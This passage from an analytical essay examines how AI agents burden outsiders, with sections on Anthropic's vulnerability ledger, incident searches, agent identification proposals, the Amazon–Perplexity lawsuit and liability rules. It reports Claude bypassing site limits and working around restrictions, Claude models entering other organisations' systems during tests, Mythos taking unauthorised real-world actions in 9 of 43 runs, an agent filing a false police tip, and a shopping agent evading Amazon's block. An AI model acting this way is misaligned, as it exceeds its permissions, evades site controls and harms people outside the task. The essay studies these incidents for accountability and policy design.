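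Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This separates outsiders from the agent, as a fence separates workers from a factory robot, and the company bears the burden because its tests become less realistic. The same measure can't protect outsiders from agents that customers use, since those agents need the web to do their jobs.

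### Repairing the flaws that AI finds

Even reports of real software flaws, which may protect millions of users, can leave a few maintainers with too much to do. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give selected companies and open-source organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports some of the flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them.

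In November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. About 4 per cent of the flaws in these two groups were therefore marked as fixed. (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 5,087 as disclosed, four more than the two groups added together.)

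VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, a share of only 0.6 per cent. This comparison is unfair because most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked or reported, and maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. The change since September is more worrying; the earlier figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

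| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In about two months, the number of reported flaws waiting for a fix rose by 2,770, and the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Maintainers may be falling far behind, but the ledger may also be missing fixes they have already made, because Anthropic published it in May and didn't update it until early September. The curl team alone had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's November email by the time Stenberg wrote about them later that autumn, twice the number of fixes added to the whole ledger in two months. But curl has people working on it full-time, and a project that one volunteer looks after in the evenings could not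 keep up that pace.

The ledger also leaves out some of the benefit, because it doesn't include flaws that companies find in their own products and fix quietly. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's count with Anthropic's own figures, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can do this through Glasswing. These companies also have staff to deal with the reports and customers who pay for the products.

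VulnCheck found 442 numbered vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Attackers had used only two of them. That could mean most of the flaws weren't very dangerous, or that people fixed them in time. An unfixed flaw is a problem even if nobody reports it, and attackers also have AI tools.

By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had only enough people to check about 6,000 by hand. VulnCheck argues that OSS Scanner moves this checking to maintainers. It cites curl, which it says decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. VulnCheck is right that maintainers do the checking, but nearly all the reports that curl rejected as vulnerabilities were still bugs. Curl had also volunteered for the service and could leave it, unlike a pedestrian in front of a delivery robot.

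The choice of what to count may also explain why Anthropic's figures look much better than curl's. Outside reviewers confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings they examined. A similar share of curl's reports, 91 per cent, described a real problem, but only 11 per cent described a vulnerability. If the reviewers were more willing than Stenberg to call a bug a vulnerability, both sets of figures could be accurate.

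### How often agents cause such work

None of these reports can show how often agents make work for outsiders. To calculate Waymo's crash rate, the insurance institute needed both the number of crashes and the number of miles driven. Nobody publishes an equivalent total for agents, such as how many forms they submit or websites they visit.

Companies also find only the incidents they search for. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched its records this summer after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth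 incident, from January.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other incident as serious. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own tests. But dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because many of those transcripts probably came from systems without internet access. The method also relied on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by others.

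Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have produced one of the few figures that give the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. They gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, which is very high, but the institute had deliberately left internet access on and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Such actions were not an isolated event in that test, though the rate can't be applied to everyday uses such as booking a restaurant table.

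Counting disclosures would be an even worse way to compare companies, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never checks. The people affected can't easily correct the count because they may not know an AI was involved. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI had sent it.

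Records kept by the people who receive the work are more useful for measuring trends. curl tracks the reports it gets, and Wikimedia measures its traffic, so both can show that their burden has grown. But maintainers who are coping well have less reason to write about their workload. Stenberg, who sits on other projects' security teams, thinks the effect of a pause like curl's may depend a lot on the project. Shambaugh's dispute is a single case, which news sites covered because it was strange. A maintainer who closes ten unwanted requests from agents every week would lose more time than he did, and would probably never appear in an incident report.

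## Proposals on who should adapt to AI agents

People who receive unwanted work from an AI agent usually have to deal with it before they know who sent it, if they ever find out. Researchers, companies and courts disagree about how to change this. Some would make deployers identify their agents and take responsibility for what the agents do. Others would prepare the rest of society, because they expect capable AI to spread regardless of the rules its makers follow. Hosts, the people who run a website or a software project, often want to set their own terms for agents. A country could combine these approaches, but each puts the burden on a different group.

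### Making deployers responsible

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as training drivers does not make roads safe without traffic lights and speed cameras. They want shared technical systems outside the agent, starting with identification. An agent ID would be a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent. Identity binding would link that copy to a legally responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when somebody had a legal claim. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the victim of a harmful agent currently sees only the interaction and has no direct way to connect it to the operator.

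The false tip in Philadelphia shows how these systems might work together. If the police website had required an ID from agents, the police could have traced the tip on the day it arrived, instead of waiting for Anthropic to tell them. An oversight layer, which holds an agent's risky actions until someone approves them, might have stopped Claude from submitting the form. If the tip had gone through, a rollback system could have withdrawn it, and an incident report could have warned other police forces.

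Chan and colleagues also suggest agent channels, which are separate entrances to a website that only agents would use. A host could close this entrance in an emergency without shutting people out. To attract agents, the host could allow them more requests there than on its ordinary pages. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that setting up these channels might be urgent, because agents were still bad at using pages designed for people but could soon improve. Agents now shop through ordinary web pages, so deployers have less reason to use a special entrance.

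The case for giving deployers this work is that they choose what their agents may do, earn money from them and can change many copies at once. Deployers are therefore often the cheapest cost avoider. They also know that the agents exist, which outsiders may not know.

But criminals would ignore an ID rule that careful deployers followed. An agent without an ID can look just like an anonymous person. A police tip line has to accept anonymous people, because some witnesses would stay away if they had to prove who they were. Certificates of good behaviour can also mislead. Chan and colleagues cite a privacy-certification scheme for websites in which the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

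Supporters can reply that number plates are useful even though some drivers steal them. The false tip came from a large company that would presumably have followed a rule on IDs. Some of the systems also work without wide adoption. A single deployer can install an oversight layer and prevent harm straight away, although an ID is useless until hosts recognise it.

It also matters who can stop an agent. Oversight layers would mostly serve the agent's user or the user's employer, although Chan and colleagues say that others who deal with the agent could use them. In *The Jersey Pump Principle*, an opinion piece, Dressel (2026) describes a cord in Toyota's factories that let any worker halt the assembly line. He also recalls activists immobilising robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, a way to stop the cars that the companies had not provided. California's fire crews now have an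 official way to order driverless cars away electronically. For agents, the equivalent might be a standard message for ordering a deployer to withdraw all its agents from a site.

Measures that make mistakes easy to fix can encourage carelessness. Chan and colleagues note that if rollbacks were always available, developers and users would have less reason to watch their agents, and whoever ran the rollback system would bear the cost. They suggest charging for rollbacks through insurance. A rollback also can't restore the hours someone spent on a false report before it was withdrawn.

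### Preparing the rest of society

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) expects limits on AI developers to become less effective. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Anyone with a copy of a model may also be able to remove its safeguards cheaply. And restricting the information a model has about viruses could hinder scientists who fight disease, as well as hindering terrorists.

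They therefore ask what society can do once people have a given AI capability. It can make harmful uses harder or more costly (avoidance), keep those uses from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). The curl project took similar steps. Ending the bounty gave people less reason to send worthless reports, asking for reproducers made reports easier to check, and the month's pause let the maintainers recover.

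Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments set up incident-reporting systems, educate the public about AI and support defensive AI, such as models that find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them. They also want AI companies to release their strongest models in stages, so that others have time to prepare. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, but early access is less useful to a software project that has nobody free to fix the flaws.

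A deployer could use "societal adaptation" as a euphemism for making other people cope with its system. Bernardi and colleagues cite the eventual fall in pedestrian collisions in Britain as an example of a society adapting to a technology. They credit speed limits, safety campaigns and greater caution by pedestrians. But some of the fall may have come from parents keeping their children off the street.

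The best reply is that they define adaptation by when society acts, which leaves open who does the work. A speed limit counts as adaptation even though drivers carry the burden, and so does punishing people who use AI to cause harm. They also want adaptation to complement limits on developers, not replace them. This answers the charge that they are blaming the victim, but it doesn't settle who pays. They ask governments, philanthropists and private organisations for money without saying how much each should give, and until someone funds the work, volunteers are doing it unpaid.

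### Letting the host set the terms

A host may know things that no general rule could take into account. matplotlib's maintainers knew which tasks they wanted to keep for beginners, and curl's maintainers knew when they needed a break. The host also experiences many of the benefits and harms of each visit, so it has good reason to weigh them. It can change its rules within a day if they turn out badly.

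A host would publish its terms and admit, limit, charge or refuse each agent. This works only if agents identify themselves, so hosts still depend on deployers to make sure they do. Amazon has used its robots.txt file to tell some of OpenAI's bots to stay out, but EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the file isn't legally binding.

EMARKETER also links Amazon's decision to its advertising revenue, which suggests how hosts could abuse this power. A shop might ban agents because they overload its servers, or because they ignore its adverts and find a cheaper product elsewhere. Amazon tried to exclude a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, which said that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor" in a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive.

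Amazon compares itself to a restaurant, which can decide whether to take orders through a delivery app. The argument works well for a small restaurant, because customers can easily go elsewhere, but it is weaker for a dominant shop and weaker still for a government office that people have to deal with. A reasonable compromise would let any host require agents to identify themselves and limit their traffic, but hosts that people can't easily avoid would have to justify banning agents completely.

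### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon tried to block the assistant in August 2025. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing what the agent was doing in Amazon's store and said it had asked the company several times to stop. Amazon sued in November, alleging that Perplexity had released a version that got round the August block within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. If Amazon's engineers couldn't keep an agent out for more than a day, a volunteer project has little chance of doing so.

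Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the case depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) explains that the Comet browser runs on the shopper's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any other browser would. Its assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the site. On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

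In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. About a week later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the hacking law, so the shopper was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice". Amazon asked for further review, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

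The ruling is limited in scope. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service for users.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an agent made by Meta, with a message that unauthorised agents break conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could not see passwords. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin,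 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling applied only to the facts then before the judges, so different facts could lead to a different result.

If hosts can rely on contracts but not on hacking law, some of the burden moves to the agents' users, who would have to check every site's terms before sending an agent there. The law professor Eric Goldman, who added comments to McCarthy's post, worries that people could take on serious legal risk just by running ordinary errands. He also acknowledges that Amazon had clearly said what it wanted and that hosts need some power to keep out attackers, but he expects them to claim more than they need. None of this would help a volunteer project much, because it can't afford to sue either the user or the company behind the agent.

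### Disclosure, AI literacy and liability

Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could build on existing duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI. They cite Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The article covers systems meant to interact directly with people, such as customer-service chatbots, but it is less clear how it applies to an agent that fills in a form for somebody to read a week later. Even with disclosure, the police could know that an AI sent a false tip without knowing whose AI it was.

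The Act's rule on AI literacy, Article 4, does even less for outsiders. As adopted in 2024, it requires companies that supply or use AI systems to make sure that their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, know enough about AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed softening this requirement. A company could obey the original rule without teaching anything to the maintainers and police officers who receive its agents' work. The public education that Bernardi and colleagues recommend would reach many more people, but maintainers would still have to read the reports, however well they understood AI.

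Liability law works best for physical harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, treats software as a product, so a maker can owe compensation for a defective AI system even if it wasn't negligent. The directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but not the free time a maintainer loses. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit left it to courts in other cases to decide claims against agent companies under ordinary tort law, such as negligence.

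Courts will also have to decide whether to attribute an agent's actions to its user or its developer. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) warns that agents could open "responsibility gaps", in which nobody is accountable for a harmful action. It describes two ways to design an agent. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, so it will be reckless if its user is. An off-the-shelf tool works within limits on risk that its developer sets. It seems natural to hold users responsible for proxies and developers for tools, but calling an agent a tool doesn't settle who should be responsible for its mistakes. The Ninth Circuit called Comet's assistant a tool and concluded that the user, not the developer, was accessing the site. This doesn't conflict with holding developers responsible for tools, because the court was interpreting one word in a hacking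 law.

### Who should buy the filter

An invented example shows why deployers may do nothing even when a precaution is cheap. Someone uses an agent to write 1,000 bug reports, at a cost of $500, and send them to a software project. The maintainers spend $20 checking each report, or $20,000 in all. For $2,000, the sender could buy a filter that removes 90 per cent of the reports before they go out. In the simplest case, every report it removes is worthless.

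| | Sender pays | Maintainers pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $500 | $20,000 | $20,500 |
| Sender buys the filter | $2,500 | $2,000 | $4,500 |
| Maintainers buy the filter | $500 | $4,000 | $4,500 |
| Sender buys the filter and pays for checking | $4,500 | $0 | $4,500 |

The filter saves $16,000 overall, but the sender who buys it spends an extra $2,000 and the maintainers get the whole saving. A sender who cares only about their own costs won't buy it, however large the saving, though a considerate one might.

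By Coase's reasoning, the maintainers could pay the sender to install the filter, since it is worth $18,000 to them. That might work with a single sender they know. It would work badly with thousands of anonymous senders, because anyone could demand payment by threatening to send more reports.

A charge would work better. If the sender had to pay a fixed amount for each report, the filter would save them the charge on 900 reports, so it would be worth buying if the charge were above $2,000 ÷ 900, or about $2.22. A charge of $20 would cover the cost of checking and give the result in the last row of the table. But it would also discourage a volunteer who has found one real flaw and isn't quite sure about it. A deposit that the project returns if the report is useful would avoid most of that discouragement. It would also work on anonymous senders, since the project could refuse to read a report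 until the deposit arrived.

The total in the table is the same whether the sender or the maintainers buy the filter, so the table doesn't show that the sender should always buy it. If one sender writes to ten projects, one filter for the sender costs $2,000, while filters for all ten projects cost $20,000. If ten senders write to one project, it is cheaper for the project to buy the filter. With many senders and many projects, it may be cheapest for the company that supplies the AI model to build one filter for all its customers, though this wouldn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

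A real filter also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 reports describe real flaws and the filter discards 10 of them. Since the other savings come to $16,000, the filter is worth having only if missing a flaw costs less than $1,600 on average. That is probably true for small bugs like most of those in Anthropic's November email to curl, but probably not for a flaw as serious as the one Anthropic reported to curl in September.

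### How agents differ from cars and robots

A company has to buy each delivery robot it uses, but copying an agent takes little more than the computing time to run it. Shavell's point about activity levels therefore applies even more strongly to agents, because care in each action achieves little if the number of actions is almost unlimited. In Seoul, single seconds could add up to hours because so many people used the pavement, and one person running an agent can produce the same effect. Britain's 1865 requirement of a crew of three for every vehicle would be hard to copy for agents. If somebody had to approve each of an agent's actions, there would be little point in having the agent, and Chan and colleagues expect people to start ignoring warnings that come too often.

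Deployers can also correct all the agents running on their own servers at the same time, whereas Los Angeles had to teach its pedestrians street by street. This strengthens the case for making the machine adapt. But Waymo's school-bus violations continued after a software update that was supposed to stop them, so somebody outside the company still needs to check that a central correction works. Waymo also made its cars more assertive through changes of the same kind, and a deployer could make all its agents less considerate just as quickly. Agents on people's own computers may never receive the correction.

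Roads need fairly uniform rules because people can't learn a new set at every corner. An agent can easily read a site's rules each time it arrives, so hosts can reasonably have more say over agents than the residents of a street have over traffic. However, an agent may not obey the rules it reads. Anthropic found that Claude often worked around restrictions when it couldn't finish a task. Pedestrians in Los Angeles also ignored signs until police blew whistles at them and crowds laughed. Ridicule is unlikely to work as well on an agent, though it might work on the company behind it if people know which company that is.

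A pedestrian can usually see a car coming, but the police in Philadelphia didn't know that an AI had visited their site. It makes little sense to expect care from people who can't see the danger, so contributory negligence is a much weaker defence here. The fence is a better model, because it protects people who aren't paying attention.

Making agents visible can make them easier to exploit, because people can take advantage of a machine they recognise as cautious, as Millard-Ball noted of cars. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use IDs to pick out particular agents and trick them into handing over information or money. Keeping the owner's name with an intermediary would reduce this risk, though an attacker could still learn which agents are easy to fool.

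Stepping aside is also harder online. A maintainer who skips a report may leave millions of people with an unsafe program, and closing the project to all reports for a month is more like staying off the street than stepping aside. So the observation that most accommodations are tiny doesn't apply to agents, at least for the people who have to check the agents' work.

But people who receive agents' work can use agents too. A maintainer's agent could test incoming reports and discard those that don't work, which might sometimes make the maintainer the cheapest cost avoider. If everybody had an equally good agent, the risks might become reciprocal in Fletcher's sense, like those between two drivers. However, most American city families still had no car around 1930, and they had to follow rules that suited drivers. Chan and colleagues see a similar danger that agents will cooperate well with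 each other at the expense of people less able to use them. The maintainer would also be paying to filter the sender's reports, and the sender would have even less reason to send fewer. Charging senders for the maintainer's agent would solve this, but only if somebody can find them or ask them for a deposit first.
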